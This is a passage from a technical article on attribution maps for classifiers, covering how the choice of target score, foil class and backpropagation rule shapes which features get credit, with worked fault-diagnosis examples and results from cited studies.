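|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 over normal: $4x_1 - 8$ | $(16, 0, 0)$ | $(16, 0, 0)$ |
| Fault 1 over fault 2: $4x_1 - 4x_2$ | $(16, 0, 0)$ | $(16, 16, 0)$ |

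Sensor 2 gets credit only when both the target score and the baseline refer to fault 2. It then gets as much credit as sensor 1, because its reading is normal. If the target score compares fault 1 with normal operation, sensor 2 has no weight in the score and gets no credit, whatever the baseline. If the target score refers to fault 2 but the baseline is normal operation, sensor 2 is already at its baseline value, so it gets no credit even though the score depends on it.

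An engineer who asks why the alarm was for fault 1 rather than fault 2, but uses the usual baseline of normal operation, will therefore not learn that sensor 2 mattered. The map $(16,16,0)$ correctly describes what separates this reading from a typical fault 2, although by the claim at the start of this section it is wrong because it credits the sensor of fault 2. The same map would be misleading as an answer to "why is there a fault?".

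A common baseline is the average over the data, which does not represent any specific alternative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why the output is $f(x)$ rather than its expected value, and objects that there may be no possible case whose output is that expected value. In the three-fault example, the average reading over the four classes is $(1,1,1)$, which is not typical of any of them. With this baseline, the contributions to the score for fault 1 over fault 2 are 12, 4 and 0. Sensor 2 now gets a quarter of the credit because its reading is below an average that includes fault 2.

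With sensors, the presence of one symptom and the absence of another appear in different places, but in a photograph, the setter's snout occupies the pixels where a spaniel's would be. Hesse and colleagues point out that it is therefore hard to tell from explanations that swap parts between images whether the network relied on the setter's snout, the absence of a spaniel's snout, or both.

### A class predicted by what is missing

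With only two classes, the foil is always the other class. But a classifier can learn to detect only one class, such as dogs, and predict the other whenever it doesn't find the first. The answer to "why cat rather than dog?" would then be that the image contains no dog, and no pixel in a photograph of a cat shows that.

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, may have come across such classifiers by accident while testing whether attribution maps can reveal a bias in the training data. They took photographs of cats and dogs and made a second version of the dataset in which every cat image also contained a ball, placed at random without overlapping the cat. They trained two image networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, on each version. The networks trained without balls classified 97% and 89% of the ordinary test images correctly. Those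 trained with balls classified only 74% and 80% of the same images correctly, which confirms that they relied on the ball.

Schaaf and colleagues then computed maps with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that does not use gradients), integrated gradients and LRP for correctly classified validation images that included the balls. They measured what share of each map's relevance fell inside a box around the animal. They also replaced the most relevant regions with random pixels, one 9-by-9 patch at a time for 100 steps, and recorded the average drop in the prediction, which should be large if the marked pixels affect the network's prediction.

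In the networks trained without balls, the two measurements disagree. Between 70% and 90% of the relevance in the cat maps fell on the cat, so the maps look right. But destroying the marked pixels lowered the prediction by only 0.00 to 0.05 for cats, compared with 0.18 to 0.50 for dogs. In the networks trained with balls, the pattern largely reversed:

| Network | Average drop, cat images | Average drop, dog images |
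|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, no balls | 0.00–0.05 | 0.18–0.36 |
| MobileNet, no balls | 0.02–0.03 | 0.34–0.50 |
| EfficientNet, balls | 0.11–0.72 | 0.00–0.01 |
| MobileNet, balls | 0.07–0.35 | 0.13–0.15 |

The ranges cover the four attribution methods. For the MobileNet trained with balls, only LRP and integrated gradients show the reversal.

Schaaf and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on the features of one class, the dog when there are no balls and the ball when there are. If so, the first two networks predict "cat" because the other class is absent. Their cat maps are then misleading, even though they mark only the cat and so satisfy the rule that a map for one class should not credit another.

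The evidence for this reading is indirect. Replacing the cat with random pixels removes it without adding a dog, so a network that predicts "cat" by default would keep its prediction, as these networks did. But a network would also keep its prediction if random pixels happened to raise its cat score. The high share of relevance on the cat is weak evidence too, because a share doesn't measure the total amount of relevance, and Schaaf and colleagues note that the box around the cat often covers a large part of the image. A more direct test would be to paste a dog into a cat image, or to compute the cat map on dog images, as Hesse and colleagues do for other classes.

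### The model's reasons and the physical cause

A question such as "why fault 1 rather than fault 2?" can be about the classifier or about the plant. The fault causes the sensor readings, which in turn cause the classifier's output. The normal reading on sensor 2 helped the classifier choose fault 1, but it did not help cause fault 1. That reading is useful to an engineer checking whether the classifier can tell the two faults apart, but not to one looking for the part to repair.

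Merrick and Taly give an example in which the two purposes require different attributions. A model recommends applicants to a moving company and accepts every man and no woman. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, one version of SHAP assigns 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. Another version ignores this correlation and assigns 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. Only the second version describes the model, which doesn't use lifting ability. The first would hide the model's discrimination from an auditor. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise recommends ignoring correlations to explain the model, and using them, or preferably a causal model of how the variables affect each other, to explain the system that produced the data.

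Zhuo and colleagues score the two goals separately. Their "correctness" measures how well a map ranks a fault's known root variables above the rest; a random ranking would score 0.5. Their "consistency" measures how quickly the classifier's confidence in the fault rises as the variables of a normal sample take on their faulty values, starting with those the map ranks highest. On the Tennessee Eastman classifier, the gradient map scored 0.573 for correctness and 0.732 for consistency. Integrated gradients described the classifier better, with a consistency of 0.886, but their correctness of 0.415 was worse than chance. Even the consistency score depends on a foil, because it starts from a normal sample. A map that correctly explained why the classifier preferred fault 6 to another fault could do badly on both measures.

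## Why a single logit is an ambiguous thing to explain

Most attribution maps explain the logit of one class, but a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. All the logits may contain the same function of the input, called their common part. This common part does not affect any probability, but it appears in every map that explains a single logit.

### Adding the same function to every logit

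Adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to the logit of every class leaves the differences between the logits unchanged, since $(S_j+g)-(S_c+g)=S_j-S_c$. Every probability therefore stays the same too.

The two classifiers agree on every input, but their attribution maps differ. For gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, so adding $g$ to each logit adds the map of $g$ to that logit's map.

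In the three-fault example, suppose the sensors read $(4,3,0)$. The logits of normal operation and the three faults are 0, 8, 4 and $-8$, and fault 1 has a probability of 0.982. With a baseline of zero, the map for fault 1 is $(16,0,0)$. Adding $4x_2$ to every logit turns them into 12, 20, 16 and 4. The probabilities stay the same, but the map for fault 1 becomes $(16,12,0)$, and the sensor of fault 2 now gets three quarters as much credit as the right one. Other choices of $g$ give other maps:

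| Added to every logit | Logit of fault 1 | Map for fault 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4x_1-8$ | $(16,0,0)$ |
| $4x_2$ | $4x_1+4x_2-8$ | $(16,12,0)$ |
| $-4x_1$ | $-8$ | $(0,0,0)$ |
| Minus the average logit | $3x_1-x_2-x_3-2$ | $(12,-3,0)$ |
| $-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ | $-\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu_1\rVert^2$ | $(8,-4.5,0)$ |

Here $\mu_1=(4,0,0)$ is the mean reading under fault 1, and the last map uses integrated gradients because its logit is not linear. All five rows describe the same classifier. In the third row the map for fault 1 is empty, although the classifier detects the fault just as well as before.

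A large term shared by all the logits can also make the maps of different classes alike. For example, adding $400x_2$ to every logit changes the maps for faults 1 and 2 to $(16,1200,0)$ and $(0,1212,0)$.

Wang and Wang make this argument for linear classifiers. If the weight of one variable rises by the same amount $\delta$ for every class, the variable's score rises by $\delta x_i$ in every map, while the predictions and the way the model reaches them stay the same. Wang and Wang conclude that such scores are not a proper way to explain a classification. They also compare two standard designs for a two-class classifier. One has a single output $S$, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-S})$ turns into a probability, and the weights of that output explain the decision. The other has two outputs and a softmax, and only the difference between the two weight vectors explains the decision.

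The argument also applies to nonlinear models. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function, so logit gradients can take any form without affecting the predictions. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, show the effect on photographs. They built two final layers that give every image the same probabilities and computed LRP maps with each. They then placed images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. The share was 65.7% with one final layer and 11.9% with the other.

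### The logits a network actually has

A trained network has only one set of logits, so if its logit for fault 1 contains $4x_2$, sensor 2 does raise that logit. The map $(16,12,0)$ then correctly describes the logit, but not the network's decision. An engineer who reads the 12 as support for fault 1 would expect the diagnosis to weaken if sensor 2 returned to normal, but the probability of fault 1 would rise from 0.982 to 0.9997.

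A better version of the reply is that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary common parts. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive how this loss changes with each logit:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial S_c} = P_c - t_c$$

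where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes. It follows that each step of plain gradient descent changes the final layer's weight vectors by amounts that cancel out, so their average stays where it started. In the three-fault example, a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and has enough data ends up with the logits in the fourth row of the table, and with the map $(12,-3,0)$. In a large network the starting weights are small random numbers, and their average over many classes is close to zero.

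The actual logits are therefore far from arbitrary, but the starting weights and the training procedure, rather than the data, determine their common part. For a network trained in this way, the map of a single logit is roughly a comparison with the average class. The reader may not have wanted that comparison, and it causes the class smearing in the three-fault example.

*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) changes the target score of Grad-CAM from one logit to the difference between that logit and the mean of the others. On four ordinary ImageNet networks, its maps matched those of Grad-CAM. This may be because the logits sum to nearly zero, in which case subtracting the mean of the others only multiplies the logit by a constant, which disappears when the map is rescaled. Piland and colleagues also trained networks to move their Grad-CAM maps to the edges of the image while keeping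 their accuracy, and the DiffGradCAM maps resisted this manipulation better. An auditor who can't trust a network's supplier therefore can't assume that the two methods will give the same map.

Srinivas and Fleuret offer another account of why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful. They interpret each logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant, so it measures how typical an image is of its class. The last row of the table shows such a logit. In that row, sensor 2 lowers the logit for fault 1 because a reading of 3 is unusual under fault 1, and it would lower the logit for normal operation by the same amount.

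To test this idea, they trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective that made its logits behave more like log densities, and another had one with the opposite effect. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise them. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the version with better densities and 16% from the version with worse ones. The gradients of the better version were also better at finding pixels that could be replaced without reducing accuracy, even that of the ordinary network. However, the classifier recognised 80% of the images from a version trained only to have small gradients, so smoothness may account for part of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients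 describe this implicit density model rather than how the network tells classes apart, and they advise against using them to interpret classifiers.

### Explaining the probability

The common part disappears if the target score is the probability. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j P_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

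Adding the same function to every logit adds its derivative to both terms in the brackets, so it cancels. The other classes now enter the map, each weighted by its probability. A variable therefore raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the scores. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) state this result in *ECSEL* for a classifier with an explicit formula for each class score.

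At the reading $(4,3,0)$, the derivatives of the fault 1 probability are 0.072 for sensor 1 and $-0.071$ for sensor 2. Fault 2 is the only close alternative to fault 1, so lowering sensor 2 increases the fault 1 probability almost as much as raising sensor 1 does.

In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps for a class's logit and its probability, using a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog, but the map for the probability doesn't. Cai proves that, before the final ReLU, the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between the logit maps, so regions that also score highly for another likely class lose credit.

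Wang and Wang give an example in which explaining the probability instead of the logit reverses the result. For a photograph of a black-footed albatross, a network assigned a probability of 0.731 to "northern fulmar" and 0.221 to "albatross". They blurred the pixels with negative scores in the albatross map, which should have raised the albatross probability. With the Grad-CAM map of the logit, it fell to 0.013. With their contrastive version, which is equivalent to explaining the probability, it rose to 0.835. This is only one example, but it tests the map by its effect on the prediction instead of by whether it looks right.

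Methods that remove parts of the input are also affected. Sakowicz (2022) tested a grid of dog and cat cells in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*. The cat cell got a low score for "dog" because showing it shifted some of the softmax probability to "cat".

The same happens in the three-fault example if we replace sensor 2's reading with zero. The original logit of fault 1 stays at 8, so sensor 2 gets a score of 0. The probability of fault 1 rises by 0.018, so the score is $-0.018$ when the probability is the target. The cat cell's low score can therefore come entirely from a rise in the cat's logit, so it doesn't mean that the cat makes the dog harder to detect.

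Logits and probabilities are easy to confuse as targets in practice. Wang and Wang note that classifiers in the software library PyTorch usually end at the logits. Popular tools therefore often apply integrated gradients to a logit, although the method's creators explained probabilities. Lerma and Lucas found the opposite mix-up with Grad-CAM. Its creators used logits, but some programs apply it to probabilities.

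### Saturation and log-odds

The drawback of probabilities is saturation, meaning that their gradients vanish as the network becomes confident. If $P_c$ is close to 1, the weighted average in the formula almost equals the derivative of $S_c$, and the two cancel. Cai shows a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that a network classified with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

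Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its derivative is the bracket in the formula without the factor $P_c$ in front, so it also vanishes when $P_c$ approaches 1. The log-odds, $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$, avoid this:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j\neq c}\frac{P_j}{1-P_c}\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}$$

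The competitors' weights now sum to one however small their probabilities, and the common part still cancels. The table compares the gradients in the three-fault example for an uncertain and a more confident diagnosis of fault 1.

| Target score | Gradient at $(4,3,0)$ | Gradient at $(4,0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit | $(4,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(4,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| Probability | $(0.072,\ -0.071,\ 0.000)$ | $(0.001,\ 0.000,\ 0.000)$ |
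| Log-odds | $(4,\ -3.93,\ 0.00)$ | $(4,\ 0.00,\ 0.00)$ |

For a single gradient map, the derivatives of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds differ only by a factor that is the same for every variable. Rescaling each map to its own maximum, as is usual for Grad-CAM, therefore makes all three look the same. This explains why Lerma and Lucas saw hardly any difference when they tried the logarithm with Grad-CAM. The log-odds help when the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. Single-precision arithmetic rounds $1-10^{-15}$ to exactly 1, which would explain the failed axolotl map.

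The choice matters more for methods that average over a path, because the factor changes along it. Integrated gradients of the probability, taken from a baseline of zero to $(4,3,0)$, give sensors 1 and 2 scores of about 1.24 and $-0.25$. These add up to the rise in probability, even though the gradient is small at the end of the path. For the log-odds, the scores are 16 and about $-4.0$.

Cai's remedy is to add the logit to the logarithm of the probability. The logit keeps the gradient from vanishing, but it also brings back the common part. For a very confident prediction, the log-probability term contributes almost nothing, so the result is again the single-logit map.

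Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, especially for path methods such as integrated gradients, but say that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of saturation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the reverse, with Grad-CAM-family methods performing better with probabilities and integration-based methods performing better with logits. This result shows that saturation alone doesn't predict which target works better. It doesn't refute the argument about the common part, since a logit map can score well on the networks tested and still change when the same quantity is added to every logit.

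Gradients can be unreliable even when they explain a probability rather than a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, high-frequency wave to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. Two networks with almost identical probabilities can therefore have different gradient maps.

### Changing the training

Another approach is to train the network with a loss that constrains the common part of its logits. Gairola and colleagues froze pretrained image networks and fitted a new final linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained one version of this layer with ordinary cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own sigmoid. With binary cross-entropy, adding a positive number to every logit raises the loss on the wrong classes, so the common part now affects the loss.

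The LRP maps improved greatly on the grid test. The DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL networks were first trained on images without labels, and the CLIP network on images with captions.

| Frozen network | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved. Grad-CAM and input times gradient improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret.

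Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that the common part explains these gains. The two equivalent final layers show that it can have an effect this large, but not that it caused the low scores under ordinary training. Binary cross-entropy also changes what each logit means. Some further gains were unrelated to the loss. For example, replacing the linear layer with three B-cos layers raised the score of integrated gradients on DINO from 70% to 89%. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to subtract the average logit from the layer trained with cross-entropy and see how much the maps improve.

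Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, keep the original classifier and add a second one to produce the maps. They copy the final part of a trained network, give the copy a sigmoid for each class, and train only the copy. Each photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all others, so the loss gives positive examples more weight. The softmax branch chooses the class, and the sigmoid branch supplies the map. Oh and Noh drop all negative weights from the map. The classifier's accuracy cannot change because its branch is frozen.

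To evaluate the maps, they multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the score of the predicted class dropped. On photographs of cars, the average drop for Grad-CAM with the network VGG-16 fell from 56.1% to 10.0%. On photographs of birds, the average drop for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, with the network ResNet-50 fell from 44.2% to 13.9%. Oh and Noh describe the exceptions as minor, but the drop for CAM on cars with VGG-16 rose from 31.5% to 43.6%. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's accuracy at finding both the class and the position of objects rose from 37.0% to 44.7% with VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with ResNet-50.

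A more basic problem with the second branch is that its map explains a classifier that didn't make the prediction. The two branches share their features but not their weights, so the softmax branch may have relied on a feature that the sigmoid branch ignores.

The explanation of a sigmoid logit also depends on the other classes. The negative examples for one class are images of the others, although Oh and Noh say that the classes train independently. If the branch is flexible enough to learn the best answer, its logit for a class is the log-odds of that class against all the rest, up to a constant. In the three-fault example, the sigmoid logit of fault 1 would then give sensor 2 the score of $-4.0$ calculated earlier. Training with a sigmoid thus fixes the common part by using all the other classes in the training data as the foil.

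Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, keep the softmax and build the comparison into the map. They start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of an average. For networks that end in a linear layer without a constant term, the cells of the HiResCAM map $A_c$ add up exactly to the logit. Setpal and Liu show that one can add any pattern to the maps of all classes without changing the probabilities. Their ContrastiveCAM for class $c$ over class $k$ is the difference

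$$D^{c,k} = A_c - A_k$$

in which the shared pattern cancels. The sums of these maps over all cells determine the probability of class $c$.

They use the maps to train networks that rely less on the background. Let $H_{uv}$ be 1 for cells on the object and 0 for cells in the background, and let $t$ be the correct class. The loss for one image, called context-regularized cross-entropy, is

$$\log\sum_k \exp\Big(\sum_{u,v}\big[-H_{uv}D^{t,k}_{uv} + (1-H_{uv})\,|D^{t,k}_{uv}|\big]\Big)$$

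Replacing $|D|$ with $-D$ would give the ordinary cross-entropy. Because of the absolute value, a background cell raises the loss whether it favours the correct class or a competing class, so the network learns to make the difference small in the background. The classifier needs an outline of the object only during training, and another network can supply it.

Setpal and Liu tested the loss on ResNet-50 with maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the Waterbirds data, all training photographs show water birds by water and land birds on land, and some test photographs swap these backgrounds. ImageNet-BG replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, and Spawrious shows dogs in unfamiliar settings.

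| Test images | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, context-regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 38.4% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 79.8% | 88.7% |

The background's share of the map on Waterbirds fell from 59% to 10%. This drop is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the loss directly penalises background values in these maps.

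The largest gain, on Waterbirds, is also weak evidence for the value of contrastive maps. Waterbirds has only two classes, and Setpal and Liu note that an ordinary HiResCAM is already contrastive when a two-class network has a single output, so the improvement must come from the penalty on the background. Causal Feature Alignment, a rival method that also uses object outlines, reached 77.5% on the changed backgrounds, close to their 79.1%. On ImageNet, which has many classes and where removing the common part could matter, the gain on changed backgrounds was about two percentage points.

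## Why some maps hardly change with the class

Some attribution methods start from the logit of the chosen class but produce nearly the same map for every class. A better target score does not help here, because the choice of class has almost no influence on the attribution that reaches the pixels. Other methods give clearly different maps for different classes on the same image and network. In such cases, the network does separate the classes, and the similarity between the maps comes from the first kind of method.

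In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) demonstrated this with LRP on photographs that contain both zebras and elephants. The map for "zebra" marks both animals and looks the same as the map for "African elephant". For other ImageNet photographs, they computed maps for the three most likely classes and a joint map for ten classes drawn at random from the hundred most likely. On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, all four maps looked almost identical. They judged the similarity by eye, but others have measured it and worked out why it occurs.

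### Guided backpropagation approximately recovers the image

The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU unit only if the image activated that unit. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the signal coming back must be positive. If $R$ is the signal that arrives from the layer above and $y$ is the unit's input, the unit passes on

$$\text{gradient: } \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R \qquad\qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\max(R,0)$$

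Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed why this small change removes the class. Take a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Each filter $w_i$ looks at a small patch $p$ of the image, and the weight $v_{ic}$ connects the resulting unit to class $c$. The guided map for this patch is proportional to

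$$\sum_i \max(v_{ic},0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot p>0]\;w_i$$

Only filters that point at least partly in the direction of the patch enter the sum, because the others are inactive. Their components in all other directions cancel on average. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the average term is

$$\frac{s^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

This is the patch itself, up to a scaling factor. It does not depend on the class, because the positive parts of the weights $v_{ic}$ have the same average for every class. In the ordinary gradient, $v_{ic}$ keeps its sign and averages to zero, so the patch cancels and leaves only noise, which differs from class to class.

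Guided backpropagation recovers the image only if the network has many filters compared with the number of pixels each one covers. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives the whole image, guided backpropagation produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the result was less clear than from a convolutional network with 64 filters. A related method, DeconvNet, drops negative signals regardless of whether the unit was active. It recovers the image only in networks with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and so records which units were active.

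In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only the parts of the image that contain edges or other patterns the filters have learned. To explain why the class still has no effect in VGG-16, Nie and colleagues compare histograms of the weights of two units in its first fully connected layer. Because the histograms look alike, they infer that the guided maps of any two units in this layer are almost the same. If so, choosing another class only mixes nearly identical maps in different proportions. But the histograms alone cannot establish that the maps are similar, since two sets of weights can have the same distribution and still attach to entirely different features.

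The experiments give better support. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers, which combine the features into class scores, the guided map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

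*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the theory to a wider group of methods that discard negative terms during the backward pass, including some forms of LRP. Its proof also concerns a random network with one hidden layer, but it only requires weights with no preferred direction, not Gaussian ones. Nie and colleagues call the maps unrelated to the network's decisions, while Zheng and colleagues think they represent the information from the input that the network uses. The two views are partly compatible, since a guided map of a trained network shows which patches get through the convolutional layers but not which class they support.

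### Rules that pass on only positive relevance

LRP is the name of a family of rules. The version given at the start, with the small number $\epsilon_j$, does depend on the class. Gu and colleagues used another popular version, which keeps only positive contributions:

$$\rho_i = \sum_j \rho_j\,\frac{q_{ij}^+}{\sum_k q_{kj}^+}, \qquad q^+=\max(q,0)$$

As before, $q_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times its weight to unit $j$. Deep Taylor decomposition, a method that gives LRP a theoretical basis, uses the same rule in all layers whose inputs cannot be negative.

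Gu and colleagues blame the ReLUs and the pooling for the identical maps. Relevance can flow back only through active units and the positions that max-pooling selected, and these are the same for every class. This limits where relevance can go, but the amount that reaches each place can still depend on the class. The ordinary gradient, for example, is subject to the same restrictions and still changes with the class.

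Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, reject that explanation and give another. The positive rule amounts to multiplying the relevances by a matrix at each layer. The matrices depend on the image but not on the explained class, which determines only the vector at the start. All their entries are zero or positive, and Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, under conditions that fully connected layers meet. A rank-one matrix has the form $C = a\,b^T$, so for any starting vector $v$

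$$Cv = (b\cdot v)\,a$$

The result always points in the direction $a$. The starting vector affects only the factor multiplying $a$, and rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose each layer has two units. The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class B with all its relevance on the second. For comparison, the right-hand columns use shares of 120% and $-20\%$ for the first unit and $-30\%$ and 130% for the second. Each pair also adds up to 100%.

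| Layers passed | Positive shares: class A | Positive shares: class B | Signed shares: class A | Signed shares: class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.70,\ 0.30)$ | $(0.40,\ 0.60)$ | $(1.20,\ -0.20)$ | $(-0.30,\ 1.30)$ |
| 2 | $(0.61,\ 0.39)$ | $(0.52,\ 0.48)$ | $(1.50,\ -0.50)$ | $(-0.75,\ 1.75)$ |
| 5 | $(0.572,\ 0.428)$ | $(0.570,\ 0.430)$ | $(3.64,\ -2.64)$ | $(-3.96,\ 4.96)$ |

With positive shares, each unit below receives an average of the relevances above, and repeated averaging removes the differences. At every layer, the gap between the two maps shrinks to 30% of its size with positive shares and grows by half with signed shares. Negative shares make it possible to keep the maps for different classes distinct, but they do not guarantee that the gap will grow.

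Real layers differ from one another, and convolutions slow the convergence. Where a convolution covers only one position at a time, relevance cannot spread to neighboring positions, so the convergence happens separately at each position. Changing the class can then still brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but it cannot change which details stand out within a region.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet photographs, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for guided backpropagation, positive LRP and most other methods with modified backpropagation rules, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. They also sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through the networks. For nearly all the modified methods, the two vectors ended up with a cosine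 similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for positive LRP was above 0.999999.

Allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent this convergence. A common LRP rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by $-1$ still converged. With weights of 5 and $-4$, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. DeepLIFT, which propagates the difference between each unit's activation and its activation for a reference input, was the only modified method in the study that passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicts. Using a signed rule in the fully connected layers and a positive rule in the convolutional ones helped only partly. According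 to Sixt and colleagues, subtracting the maps of two classes, as contrastive LRP does, does not remove the convergence.

This insensitivity to the class can go unnoticed because most photographs in the standard datasets show a single object. A map that marks the main object looks right for the predicted class, and a test that removes the marked pixels may not expose the fault. Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9 patch around the most relevant pixel with average values and measured how much the activation for the correct class fell. On VGG16, the drop was largest for guided backpropagation, at 0.448, although its map barely depends on the class. The drop was 0.376 for the gradient, 0.371 for positive LRP and 0.081 for a random position.

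Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps may be good enough for some purposes, for example in brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features can predict the disease and there is no competing object. But the maps cannot show which features count for one diagnosis rather than another. The problem is still current. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks, which test whether a map changes when the network's weights do.

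### How far apart the maps are

A simple way to measure how much a map depends on the class is to compute the maps for two classes and take the Euclidean distance between them. Nie and colleagues did this for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. In VGG-16, the average distance was much larger between gradient maps than between guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps.

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* reports a similar pattern on 1,000 images with the network VGG19, and gives exact numbers for a small network that classifies handwritten digits:

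| Method | Average distance between the maps of two classes |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 7.18 |
| LRP with the $\epsilon$ rule | 6.88 |
| Smoothed gradient | 6.45 |
| DeconvNet | 6.42 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 3.62 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.01 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.91 |

PatternAttribution, another modified method, estimates from the data which part of each unit's input carries signal. It also converged in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. The large distance for DeconvNet fits Nie and colleagues' theory, since the tested network has only one max-pooling layer.

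The distance for deep Taylor decomposition is misleading. On VGG19, the two maps were identical for some images. For others, one class had a negative logit and its map was zero everywhere, which makes the distance large even though neither map shows anything specific to its class. Large distances can also come from noise. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, gradient maps differed much more than guided maps even when VGG-16 had random weights and so had learned no classes. A small distance is therefore better evidence of class-insensitivity than a large one is of class-sensitivity.

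Taking absolute values at the last step can also remove the differences between classes' maps. In the three-fault example with the reading $(4,3,0)$, the probability gradients of faults 1 and 2 are almost exact opposites, so their absolute values give almost identical maps.

This may partly explain why Nielsen and colleagues were more critical. They used seven methods to compute maps of one image for several classes, then correlated the pixel rankings. For most methods, the maps were highly correlated across classes; Grad-CAM was the exception. Methods that multiply by the input have another problem, because bright pixels can dominate their maps for all classes.

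### A test with generated patches

These comparisons use photographs, where nobody knows for certain which pixels the network uses for which class. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided this problem by using the network to create the evidence. They started from an image of random noise and optimised the pixels of a small patch until it activated a chosen class $a$. An extra term in the optimisation kept the patch from affecting another class $b$.

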